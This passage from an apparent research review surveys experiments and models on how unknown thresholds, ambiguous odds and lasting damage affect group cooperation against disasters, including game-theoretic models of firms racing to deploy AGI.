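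The ambiguous chance of loss also removes the equilibrium in which everyone gives €0. "At least" eight times out of ten could mean every time, so a maxmin player expects to lose everything if the group gives nothing, and he risks nothing by giving. Brañas-Garza and colleagues therefore predicted that people would give most when both things were ambiguous, and next most when only the chance of loss was.

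People gave about the same amount on average in every version: €2.75 with all the odds known (the baseline), €2.73 with an ambiguous target, €2.64 with an ambiguous chance of loss and €2.77 with both. For the ambiguous chance of loss, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30 cents less than the baseline to about 10 cents more, so a large increase is very unlikely. The spread of gifts and what people expected the other four to give did not change either.

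This is the best single experiment on the question, because it was large and its participants were not all students. However, it tests only a mild form of unknown probability. The range of 80% to 100% is narrow and well above any plausible cut-off. A maxmin player who expected the others to give €2 each would have given €2 in all four versions, so the prediction depended entirely on ambiguity moving people from one equilibrium to another. No version had a known target. The instructions did not mention that the odds were missing, so some participants may not have noticed.

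Brañas-Garza and colleagues offer several explanations. People may store probabilities so roughly that "nine out of ten" and "at least eight out of ten" feel alike. They may already be so unsure about the other players that slightly more uncertainty about the danger makes no difference. Or they may have wanted to help the group whatever the odds, which would fit their high contributions. The average group put in €13.60, more than the higher target required, so ambiguity had little room to raise contributions further.

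They also suggest that real attitudes lie between the pessimistic maxmin rule and the matching optimistic rule, which predicts lower gifts under ambiguity. Their measurements give this some support. When participants priced the same bet with known and with unknown odds, the average difference was almost zero, so a rule that assumes strong ambiguity aversion is a poor guide to their behavior. Inattention is a less convincing explanation, because the researchers found no reliable effect even among participants who did well on a test of careful reasoning.

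The one exception to the null result concerned *risk aversion*, the dislike of gambles with known odds. Risk-averse people gave less than others when all the odds were known. They also expected the rest of the group to give less, which may be why. The gap in giving largely disappeared in the two versions with an ambiguous target. It shrank by about half in the version where only the chance of loss was ambiguous, but that change was not statistically significant. So the evidence that ambiguity encourages risk-averse people to give comes from unknown targets, not from unknown chances of disaster.

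Ambiguity-averse people, however, gave relatively less when both the target and the chance of loss were ambiguous. Maxmin theory predicts the reverse, even though it should describe these people best. The researchers tested quite a few such combinations, so either pattern could be due to chance. They conclude that policymakers need not worry much about ambiguity when asking for voluntary contributions. That seems right for small departures from a known, high probability, but their data don't show whether it holds when the probability of disaster could be anywhere between 20% and 80%.

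### Protecting the group or protecting oneself

The Spanish participants could pay for the group's safety or keep their money. In many real dangers, people can also protect just themselves. Van Driessche, Boun My and Brunette (2024), in *Risk and ambiguity in a public good game*, studied the choice between collective and private protection with 192 students in Strasbourg and Nancy, divided equally among three versions of the game.

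The students played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. In every round, each student had 250 points, 200 of which they could lose to a climate disaster, and 25 tokens to divide between mitigation and adaptation. Each token spent on mitigation, a form of prevention, lowered the chance of disaster for the whole group by two-thirds of a percentage point. Each token spent on adaptation, a form of self-insurance, reduced only the student's own loss, by 2.6 points. Students had to spend every token, so the experiment measures which kind of protection they chose but not whether they would have chosen to protect themselves at all.

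In the first version, the students knew that the chance of disaster was 83.3% if nobody mitigated. In the second, it could be 96.7%, 83.3% or 70%, and the students did not know how likely each was. In all three cases, full mitigation by everyone would have cut the chance by about 67 percentage points.

Here the maxmin rule predicts less collective effort under ambiguity, the opposite of its prediction for the thief and the safe. Adaptation, like any self-insurance, is most attractive in the worst scenario. When the starting chance of disaster is 83.3%, a self-interested student should put all 25 tokens into mitigation if the other three together put in at least 49 of their 75, and none otherwise. At 96.7%, the threshold rises to 69. A maxmin student acts as if the chance is 96.7%, the worst case, so he should put nothing into mitigation unless he expects almost complete cooperation.

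The students put an average of 17.28 tokens into mitigation when they knew the chance of disaster and 16.49 when they did not, a drop of less than 5% that could easily be random variation (*p* = 0.42). They gave all 25 tokens in 27% of decisions when the chance was known and 23% when it was unknown, and gave none in about 4% of decisions in both versions. With only 16 groups in each version, though, Van Driessche and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect.

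Students who disliked ambiguity mitigated less than ambiguity-neutral ones when the chance of disaster was unknown, which fits the theory that ambiguity aversion pushes people towards self-insurance. But they also mitigated less when the chance was known. Van Driessche and colleagues suggest that these students were reacting instead to ambiguity about what the rest of the group would do. Mitigation works only if enough others join in, whereas adaptation works whatever they do, so adaptation appeals to people who don't want to depend on others.

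The third version of the game let students pay to find out which starting chance applied, and they offered money in 53% of cases. Those who learned that they faced the highest chance of disaster put 14.68 tokens into mitigation, compared with 18.35 for the middle chance and 20.23 for the lowest. This suggests that news of a worse danger can reduce collective prevention when people can protect themselves privately, although the numbers are small and the students who bought information may have differed from the rest.

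Van Driessche and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Keser and Montmarquette in which ambiguity reduced the amount group members paid to lower the probability of a common loss. The other two experiments point to little or no average effect. None of the three supports the idea that withholding the odds makes independent contributors noticeably more generous.

### When the others are rivals

In all these games, each player wants the others to be careful, and in a race each player also wants to finish first. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in this position in a game about two companies developing a technology.

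Online participants played in pairs and chose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player one step forward, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payment. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all the earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, which all players knew.

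The researchers preregistered a prediction that people would play Unsafe less often at a 90% risk than at a 60% risk. Someone who always played Unsafe and won had a 10% chance of keeping the winnings at 90% risk and a 40% chance at 60%. Yet people chose Unsafe about equally often, 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

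The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the early results, and people chose Unsafe more often in it, 64.0% of the time. This comparison is weaker than it looks because South Africans made up 69% of the players analysed in the 10% version but only 23% in the 60% version, and the difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics. Players here did not respond to the difference between a large danger and a very large one, though people may well distinguish a small danger from a large one.

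The other player seemed to matter more. In the main regressions, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Fernández Domingos and Han also report that players who fell behind took more risks, although that result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. They did not plan these tests in advance, and in the type of regression they had planned, the effect of the opponent's last move fell just short of significance.

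Participants in this race knew the probability of a setback, and a setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about ambiguity or shared catastrophe. It does suggest that when people are watching a rival, even a large change in a known probability may have little effect on them, and a change from a known to an unknown probability is subtler.

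One might expect racers to be more careful if a failure would ruin all of them. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not be. In his model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, π the probability that the system is safe, and *D* the loss each player suffers if it is not. If the loser of the race gets nothing but the shared danger, the two payoffs are

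Deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. He therefore prefers to deploy first whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

For example, with a deployment cost of 10 and an 80% chance of safety, a player will deploy for any prize above 12.5. If a catastrophe would cost him 1,000, he expects to gain from deploying only if the prize exceeds 262.5. For prizes between those two figures, he deploys even though he expects to lose, because he expects to lose even more if his rival deploys. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of catastrophe to 2,000 raises the second figure to 512.5 but doesn't change the first, so the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

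Making the chance of safety ambiguous would not change the basic result, and the size of the catastrophe would still not affect the decision. If π might be anywhere from 40% to 80%, a maxmin player who applies the same range to both lines acts as if it were 40%, and deploys for any prize above 25 instead of 12.5. He is a little more reluctant because he assumes a lower chance of enjoying the prize.

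The result depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy. Tan's player can't prevent the danger by holding back, so he is in the same position as the contributor whose €20 would leave the group €100 short. The probability of disaster affected that contributor's choice only when his own contribution could change it. If a racer's restraint might lead the rival to wait too, the second line would have to include the chance that no catastrophe happens, and its size would matter again. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which two players decide before the race starts whether to develop AGI safely. In that setting, mutual restraint can be an equilibrium if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first.

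The cancellation also requires both players' systems to be equally safe. If one player believes his own system is 80% likely to be safe and his rival's only 70%, a loss of 100 from a catastrophe gives him an extra reason, worth 10, to deploy first. This covers the whole deployment cost in the example, so he would deploy for a prize of any size. In this case, a worse catastrophe speeds up the race. A player who thought his rival's system was safer would have a reason to hold back.

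Tan's players choose only when to deploy, whereas the firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, choose how careful to be. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. If a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, and the danger rises.

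The model also has a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. The reason is close to Tan's. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win, as Dziuda explains in an article by her university's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). But in this model the outcome depends on how the industry is organised. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make development safer when there are few competitors, so restricting computing power is not always the cautious policy.

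Neither model has been tested against the behaviour of real companies, and they have different implications for a company that would prefer to go slowly. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that can convincingly commit to more safety gives its competitors a reason to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Tan's model, the rival is about to deploy anyway, so a company that promises to wait lets the rival win. Tan therefore proposes changing the payoffs directly, by making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage or by guaranteeing the loser a share of the winnings. If that share reached one half, neither company would have a reason to go first.

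## Contributions and restraint when the tipping point is unknown

People may know how much they would lose in a disaster without knowing how much effort would prevent it, or how much use of a shared resource would trigger it. In experiments, this uncertainty harms cooperation far more than a vague probability of loss does, because it changes what one person's contribution can achieve.

### Why a known threshold helps

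In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) asks what would happen if the six players in Milinski and colleagues' game could sign a treaty to pay €20 each towards the €120 target. If one player pulled out, the other five could cut their joint payment to €84, which is just enough to make paying the missing €36 worthwhile for the sixth. The five would then keep €23.20 each, and the player who left would keep €4 instead of €20. Nobody gains by leaving, so the treaty needs no penalty beyond the disaster itself. The argument assumes that the five can commit first. Barrett thinks half the groups in the 2008 experiment failed mainly because the players could not talk to each other.

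This reasoning still holds when the size of the loss is uncertain, for players who care only about expected money. The payment that brings the group to the threshold still prevents the loss for everyone, so it is worth making if the average loss is large enough.

When the threshold is uncertain, no single contribution is sure to be decisive, and the contributor's own share of the benefit may be worth less than the contribution. Barrett finds that it makes little difference whether extreme thresholds are very unlikely or only fairly unlikely. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within a range, cooperation can survive in his model only if that range is narrow.

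### The dividing line

How narrow the range must be depends on the stakes. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out the limit for a ten-player game and then tested it. Each player could contribute up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive chips at €1 each. Each chip contributed paid every player €0.05. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each player lost €15. The group had only 100 cheap chips, so reaching a threshold of about 150 required expensive ones.

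Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range *R* chips wide, and the group's total is already within that range. One more expensive chip costs the giver €1 and returns €0.05. It also lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*R*, which is worth €15/*R* to the giver. The chip is therefore worth buying if €15/*R* is at least €0.95, so *R* can be at most about 15.8. In general, the condition is

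*R* ≤ *X*/(*c* − *b*)

where *X* is each player's loss in a disaster, *c* is the cost of an expensive chip and *b* is what the giver gets back from it. Barrett and Dannenberg call the right-hand side the *dividing line*. If the range is narrower than this, there is an equilibrium in which the players give enough to rule out disaster, and another in which nobody gives anything. If the range is wider, only the second remains.

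For example, suppose the threshold lies between 140 and 160 and all ten players plan to give 16 chips. A player who gives only his ten cheap chips saves €6. He loses €0.30 in returns, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 30%, which costs him €4.50 on average. He gains €1.20 overall, while each of the other nine loses €4.80. If the range is 145 to 155 and the group plans to give 155, the same cut raises the chance of disaster to 60%. That costs him €9 on average, so he loses €3.30 overall and has no reason to give less.

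Barrett and Dannenberg ran the game with 500 students in Magdeburg, with ten groups playing each of five versions. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding, and then contributed once. The second column of the table follows from the rules of the game.

| Threshold (chips) | Value to the giver of one more €1 chip | Average group total | Groups sure to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
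|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, known | €15.05 if it completes the 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

As theory predicted, contributions collapsed when the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 chips to 20. In the 145-to-155 version, the six groups that did not reach 155 still had at least a 30% chance of escaping disaster. In the 140-to-160 version, the most generous group gave 139 chips, one too few to have any chance. Yet the average target players proposed rose from 152 chips with a known threshold to 166 with the widest range.

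The first and last rows come from the pair's earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, which also found that players still cooperated when only the size of the loss was uncertain. The theory was less accurate about how much people would give beyond the dividing line. It predicted that they would give nothing, but even with the widest range the average player gave almost eight chips, probably in part because the first ten were cheap.

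The dividing line rises with the size of the loss, so a worse disaster makes cooperation possible with a vaguer threshold. If the loss were €30 instead of €15, the line would double to about 31.6 chips, and self-interested players could then sustain cooperation in two of the versions where it failed. The number of players does not appear in the formula, although it greatly affects what the group stands to gain. In the widest version, an extra €1 chip was worth €2 to the ten players together but only €0.20 to the player who paid for it.

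### When the odds are unknown too

The students in Magdeburg knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, so they faced risk rather than ambiguity. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) went further and hid the odds. They used the ten-round game with six players and €40 each, but a group that missed the threshold was certain to lose 90% of its remaining money. Ten groups played each of three versions.

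In the first version, players knew the threshold was €120. In the second, it was equally likely to be any of 13 values from €0 to €240, in steps of €20. In the third, the possible values were the same but nobody knew the odds. Before the game, one participant went to another room and distributed 52 balls among the 13 values however they liked, without knowing what the balls were for. A draw from those balls later set the threshold. The researchers did not know the distribution either, so players had no reason to suspect them of rigging it.

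| | Known threshold | Known odds | Unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average group total | €121.20 | €101.40 | €83.00 |
| Lowest and highest group totals | €120 and €126 | €58 and €122 | €26 and €118 |
| Groups that gave at least €120 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Groups that gave at least €100 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Groups gave reliably less when they did not know the threshold. It is less certain that they gave even less when the odds were also unknown. In a simple test using the published averages and spreads, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight (*p* ≈ 0.13). Dannenberg and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between known and unknown odds once they allowed for each group's early proposals and gifts. But if unknown odds had already reduced the early gifts, that comparison may understate their effect.

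Counting the groups that reached €120 also overstates the harm uncertainty did. When all 13 thresholds are equally likely, a group maximises its expected earnings by giving €100, which gives it a 46% chance of success. Giving more lowers expected earnings because the players have less money left to protect. When the odds were known, groups gave almost exactly €100 on average, although purely selfish players could sustain at most €40.

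Early contributions seemed to matter a lot when the threshold was uncertain. Groups that gave more in the first round also gave more in the other nine, with a correlation of 0.72 under known odds and 0.78 under unknown odds. The group that gave least over the whole game had started with €6, and the group that gave most under unknown odds had started with €14. When the threshold was known, the correlation was negative, because groups that gave little at first caught up later.

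Players could also propose a group target before the first and sixth rounds. The average first proposal was between €121 and €125 in all three versions, so these proposals were little guide to what a group would do. With unknown odds, they had no reliable relation to later contributions. Dannenberg and colleagues suggest that a first payment is more convincing than a proposal because it costs money. But they did not assign groups to start well or badly, so some groups may have given more both early and late because their members were more generous.

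Questionnaire answers are consistent with players reacting to each other. When asked whether fairness had affected their decisions, 3% of players with a known threshold said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 25% of players with known odds and 40% of players with unknown odds.

### Taking less from a shared resource

Many tipping points depend on how much people take rather than how much they contribute. A fishery, for example, may collapse if the total catch passes some limit, and each crew has to decide how much to catch without knowing the limit.

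Theory suggests that ambiguity may encourage restraint. *The Effect of Environmental Uncertainty on the Tragedy of the Commons* (Aflaki, 2010) models users who follow the smooth rule and share a resource of unknown size. If they are sufficiently averse to ambiguity, they take less as the ambiguity grows.

In his example, five users each decide how much to take from a shared resource, and they all get nothing if their total exceeds its size. The size is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and an upper limit. If they know the upper limit is 500, each takes about 56 units. If the limit could be anywhere from 300 to 700, extremely ambiguity-averse users act as if it were 300 and take about 33 each. With a range of 100 to 900, they take about 11 each. Ambiguity-neutral users who weighted this range evenly would take about 61 each, slightly more than if they knew the limit was 500.

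*Experimental evidence of common pool resource use in the presence of uncertainty* (Ahsanuzzaman, Palm-Forster and Suter, 2022) tested a similar prediction with 318 students at the University of Delaware. In each round, groups of six claimed tokens from a common account. Members received what they had claimed if the group's total did not exceed a threshold, and nothing otherwise. In one version, players knew that the threshold was 100. In another, it was equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150. In the third, players knew those three values but not their odds.

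Even when the odds are known, players have a strong incentive to overclaim. If the other five claim 83 tokens in total, the sixth can claim 17 and be paid two times in three, for an average of about 11 tokens, or claim 67 and be paid one time in three, for an average of about 22. Players who care only about expected earnings therefore claim 25 each, though they would all earn more on average by claiming about 17.

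Some groups could exchange text messages for a minute and a half before each round.

| | Known threshold | Known odds | Unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claim without messages | 16.5 | 19.5 | 18.2 |
| Average claim with messages | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Claims exceeded the threshold, without messages | 23% | 62% | 55% |
| Claims exceeded the threshold, with messages | 5% | 45% | 36% |

An uncertain threshold made players claim more. They claimed slightly less when the odds were unknown than when the odds were known, as Aflaki's model would predict for ambiguity-averse users, but Ahsanuzzaman and colleagues report that the difference was not significant. They also measured players' aversion to ambiguity beforehand, and it generally did not predict how much players claimed.

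Messages reduced claims in both uncertain versions. Some of the remaining collapses were bad luck. The threshold was 50 tokens in about a third of rounds, and a group that sensibly claims 100 loses everything in those rounds. The 36% in the last column is therefore close to what a well-coordinated group could expect.

*Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) reports an experiment in which 90 groups of four used a shared resource in continuous time instead of in separate rounds. Groups that knew only that a threshold existed cooperated about as well as groups that also knew a range within which it lay. When groups later learned its exact location, what they had known earlier had no lasting effect on whether they avoided crossing it. Giving people a rough range may therefore do little to protect a resource.

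### Why ambiguity may work in opposite directions

Average contributions fell when Dannenberg and colleagues hid the odds, whereas Aflaki's model predicts more restraint and the Delaware students showed a slight, unreliable tendency towards it. The difference may be partly due to what people would have to do in the worst case. In the Delaware game, the worst case is a threshold of 50, and a group can stay within it if each member claims eight tokens, so a pessimist has a clear reason to claim less.

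In the contribution game, the worst case is a threshold of €240, which a group can reach only by giving everything it has. A player who follows the maxmin rule therefore gives nothing, because in the worst case every euro he gives is wasted, and giving nothing leaves him at least €4 of his €40. Pessimism about the threshold favours caution when people can afford to meet the worst case, and giving up when they cannot. In the experiment by Brañas-Garza and colleagues, players could easily afford the higher target, so the maxmin rule predicted larger contributions under ambiguity, but on average ambiguity had no effect on how much they gave.

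The experiments also gave players different feedback. Dannenberg and colleagues' players made ten payments towards a single outcome and saw each other's payments throughout, so one player's doubts could spread to the others. They learned nothing about the threshold until the end. In the Delaware experiment, each round started afresh and players saw the threshold after every round. Over 16 rounds, they could form a fair idea of the odds, which may have removed some of the ambiguity.

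The difference in communication is a less convincing explanation. The Delaware students could discuss their plans freely, which clearly helped, while the contributors could only propose a total. But even when the Delaware students could not send messages, their claims were similar under known and unknown odds.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since none of these experiments found a reliable difference in average behaviour between known and unknown odds. There is much stronger evidence that people behave differently when the threshold is uncertain than when it is known, both when they contribute and when they take.

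### Early warnings

If the problem is uncertainty about where the threshold lies, better science might solve it. Researchers hope to detect signs that a natural system is approaching a tipping point, such as slower recovery from small shocks. But in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, each group faced the same range of possible thresholds throughout, so the experiment did not test the effect of a warning that arrives partway through. A real warning would come after years of uncertainty, when people might already have stopped trusting one another.

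Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested a warning halfway through the game. Their 240 participants in Western Australia played a version of the ten-round game in groups of six, starting with $40 each. If a group missed the threshold, its members were certain to lose 90% of their remaining money. In three of the four versions, the threshold was at first equally likely to be any whole dollar amount from $0 to $240. In two of these three, participants unexpectedly learned before the sixth round that the range was narrower.

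| Version | Threshold in rounds 6 to 10 | Average group total | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known threshold | $120 | $119.00 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| No warning | $0 to $240 | $101.40 | 3 of 10 | 42% |
| Wide warning | $84 to $156 | $109.40 | 4 of 10 | 38% |
| Narrow warning | $108 to $132 | $124.20 | 7 of 10 | 61% |

Ninety percent of the groups with a known threshold gave at least $120, compared with 30% of those that faced the full range throughout, a statistically significant difference. The wide warning had no reliable effect. Groups that received the narrow warning gave significantly more in the last five rounds than groups without a warning. The number of groups that gave at least $120 also rose from three to seven, but with so few groups this could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.18), as could the rise in the average probability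 of avoiding disaster.

A precise warning can therefore revive contributions even after a long period of uncertainty, but only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning reached $132, the amount that would have ruled out disaster. Even the narrow range leaves an incentive to free ride. If every player gives $22, each keeps $18 for certain. If every player gives $20, the group has an even chance of disaster and each player can expect to keep $11. Yet a player who expects the others to give $22 each does slightly better by giving $20, because he can then expect to keep $18.50.

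Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that scientists may need to narrow the uncertainty to between 30% and 10% of the threshold's value. These percentages measure the distance from the middle of the range to either end, so the narrow warning put the threshold within 10% of $120. By the same measure, cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's game survived at about 3% uncertainty and had collapsed by 7%. The experiments don't share a common figure because the tolerable range depends on the size of the loss and the cost of preventing it. We can't infer from either experiment how precisely scientists would have to locate a real tipping point.

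The warnings in this experiment were unexpected and narrowed the range without moving its centre. A real warning might instead show that the threshold is closer than people thought. Hurlstone and colleagues think such news could spur groups to act or make them falter under the pressure, and that only further experiments can settle which is more likely.

Warnings may also come too late, since the best way to locate a threshold is often to get close to it. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore argue that countries should penalise free riding rather than rely on fear of the threshold. They point to the Montreal Protocol as a model. This treaty protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. Such a penalty gives each country a reason to do its share even if nobody knows where the tipping point is.

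## When the damage lasts and the danger recurs

In most of the games described so far, disaster can strike only once, at the end, and players can lose only the money they have in the game. A real catastrophe may lower incomes for decades, and a society that escapes it one year may face the same danger the next. A *persistent shock* is a loss that continues into later periods. The *hazard rate* is the probability that disaster strikes in a given period if it has not struck before.

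### The cost of a loss that never ends

Suppose a disaster would cost somebody an amount *d* every year for ever, starting a year after it strikes. If the person discounts the future at a yearly rate *r*, a loss that lies *t* years ahead counts today as *d*/(1 + *r*)^*t*, and the whole series adds up to

*d*/(1 + *r*) + *d*/(1 + *r*)² + *d*/(1 + *r*)³ + … = *d*/*r*

For example, a €2,000 deposit in a savings account at 5% interest pays €100 a year forever, so losing €100 a year forever is like losing the €2,000. The table uses the same yearly loss of €100 and adds a person who will leave after ten years and avoid the later losses.

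| Discount rate | Cost today of losing €100 a year for ever | Cost today if the person leaves after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | €5,000 | €898 |
| 5% | €2,000 | €772 |
| 10% | €1,000 | €614 |
| 25% | €400 | €357 |

Suppose a safety measure costs €1,000 and is certain to prevent the disaster. Someone with a 5% discount rate who will bear the whole loss gains €1,000 by paying for it. Someone with a 25% rate refuses. So does anyone who expects to leave after ten years, because even without discounting they would lose only €1,000 in that time, which is no more than the measure costs. The people who refuse may understand the danger and its probability, but they protect too little from the standpoint of whoever bears the rest of the loss, who may have no say in the decision.

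Persistence also affects independent contributors. In the collective-risk game, a player with €40 who expects the others to give pays his €20 share if the chance of loss is at least 50%. Now suppose a disaster would also end an income of *y* a year. The player stands to lose his wealth *w* plus *y*/*r*, so he gives his share *c* if

*p* ≥ *c*/(*w* + *y*/*r*)

With an income of €4 a year and a discount rate of 10%, the cut-off falls from 50% to 25%. With a discount rate of 40%, it falls only to 40%. If the chance of disaster is somewhere between 30% and 80%, the patient player, with the 10% rate, contributes regardless of the exact probability, while the impatient player's decision still depends on how he deals with not knowing it. A lasting loss can therefore make ambiguity about its probability matter less, but only to people who care about the later years and expect the others to contribute.

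### A hazard that nobody knows

In two hypothetical cases, a danger returns every period. In the first, everybody knows that the hazard rate is 10%. In the second, the rate is fixed at either 0% or 20%, and people consider the two values equally likely. The average hazard in the first period is 10% in both cases, but the cases differ after that.

| Safe periods so far | Hazard in the next period, if known | Average hazard in the next period, if unknown | Chance of getting this far, if known | Chance of getting this far, if unknown |
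|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 10% | 8.9% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 10% | 4.9% | 59% | 66% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.9% | 35% | 55% |

The average falls because safe periods are evidence that the hazard is zero. Five safe periods in a row would occur only about 33% of the time if the hazard were 20%, but always if it were zero. After five safe periods, the chance that the hazard is 20% has therefore dropped from 50% to about 25%, which brings the average hazard down to about 5%.

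If the hazard is known to be 10% per period, the chance of surviving ten periods is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If the hazard is constant but equally likely to be 0% or 20%, the chance is the average of 100% and 0.8¹⁰, or 55%. Over any number of periods, people are at least as likely to survive a constant hazard of unknown size as a known hazard equal to its average.

So people may relax their precautions against an unknown hazard as safe periods accumulate. Suppose a disaster would cost 100, and an effort that costs 4 per period halves the hazard. Someone who looks one period ahead would make the effort indefinitely at a known 10% hazard, because it is worth 5 each period. At the unknown hazard, the same person makes the effort at first but stops after four safe periods, when it is worth just under 4. There is then still a 40% chance that the hazard is 20%. The effort slows learning because safe periods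 are weaker evidence of a low hazard when the effort may have prevented a disaster. Without it, two safe periods would have been enough to make the effort seem not worth its cost.

This person averages the two scenarios. A maxmin chooser who considers both possible would not relax, because no number of safe periods completely rules out a 20% hazard. He values the effort at 10 in every period and keeps paying. Both people pay 4 in the first period and their choices differ only later, so ambiguity aversion matters more as time passes.

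Niu and Zou (2024), in *Robust Abatement Policy with Uncertainty About Environmental Disasters*, model a growing economy run by an ambiguity-averse decision maker. Disasters arrive at random and destroy part of the economy's capital, and the decision maker doesn't know how often to expect them. Output is proportional to capital, so a disaster that destroys 10% of the capital leaves output 10% below its former path in every later year. Greater aversion to ambiguity raises the optimal level of spending on abatement, which cuts harmful emissions, and lowers ordinary investment. Niu and Zou add that the extra abatement may raise long-run growth by limiting later damage, and that their main results hold when emissions accumulate.

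In this model, though, abatement reduces how much capital each disaster destroys, not how often disasters happen. That makes it self-insurance, which ambiguity about the chance of a loss also encourages in the one-period theory. The result doesn't necessarily hold for effort that prevents disasters. The decision maker in the main version of the model also never learns from quiet years, since the best policy depends only on the amount of capital, and has nobody else to free ride on.

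### A comparison that nobody seems to have run

The two hazards also differ in cost. Suppose disaster can strike only once and then causes losses of €100 a year forever, which have a present value of €2,000 at a 5% discount rate. The expected loss from a disaster in the first year is €200 for both hazards. Over all years, the present value of the expected loss is €1,400 if the annual probability is known to be 10%, and €840 if it is equally likely to be 0% or 20%.

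An experimenter who matched only the first-period average would therefore give the group with the unknown hazard a much safer game. If that group then spent less on prevention, the reason might be the lower total danger or sensible learning rather than attitudes to ambiguity. One solution is to draw the hazard afresh in every period, so that players can't learn about it from past safety. Another is to give the known-hazard group a rate that falls on a published schedule, from 10% to 8.9% and so on. This matches both the first-period and total danger, at least for people who start by thinking the two possible hazard rates are equally likely.

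No laboratory experiment appears to have combined an unknown probability with a lasting catastrophe, whether or not it compared groups with individuals. Brañas-Garza and colleagues varied whether the odds of a shared danger were known, but their participants decided only once, and a thief could take only the €5 each had in the safe. *Collective choices under ambiguity* (2017) notes that experiments on how groups respond to any kind of ambiguity are scarce. The nearest evidence comes from games in which the damage lasts, arrives late or recurs, but the players know the rules that produce it.

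### Damage that lasts or arrives late

*Carbon is forever* (Calzolari, Casari and Ghidoni, 2018) isolated the effect of lasting damage. In Bologna, 180 participants played in groups of four, with a 92% chance of another round after each one. Each round, every player chose to emit between 1 and 18 units. Emitting more raised the player's own income but harmed all four equally. The group did best if everyone emitted 3 units, while self-interested players who ignored the past would each emit 12.

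A unit of emissions caused expected damage of 33.375 tokens in every version of the game, but the timing differed. In one version, all of the damage came at once. In another, half of the pollution disappeared after each round. In the third, the pollution never disappeared, so a unit caused 2.67 tokens of damage every round until the game ended. Dividing 2.67 by the 8% chance of the game ending each round gives 33.375. This is the *d*/*r* formula with the chance of ending in place of the discount rate and the first loss occurring immediately.

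| | Damage at once | Pollution halves each round | Pollution never disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage per unit in the first round (tokens) | 33.4 | 18.0 | 2.7 |
| Average emissions in the first round | 8.3 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Average emissions over all rounds | 9.4 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| Groups that stayed between 3 and 7 throughout | 13% | 12% | 28% |
| Groups that ended above 15 | 9 of 45 | 8 of 45 | 19 of 60 |

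The overall averages do not differ reliably. But when pollution never disappeared, players began with significantly lower emissions than when the damage came at once, and then raised them significantly faster. Persistent pollution also seems to have widened the differences between groups, since more of them stayed close to the best outcome and more ended near the worst.

When pollution lasted, an impatient player who looked only at the current round would have emitted the full 18 units, because each unit immediately cost him less than one token. The participants instead started cautiously, which shows that people can take lasting damage into account when they expect to be there for it. However, they waited only minutes for the later damage and received all their earnings on the same day, so the experiment doesn't test whether people would do the same across a lifetime.

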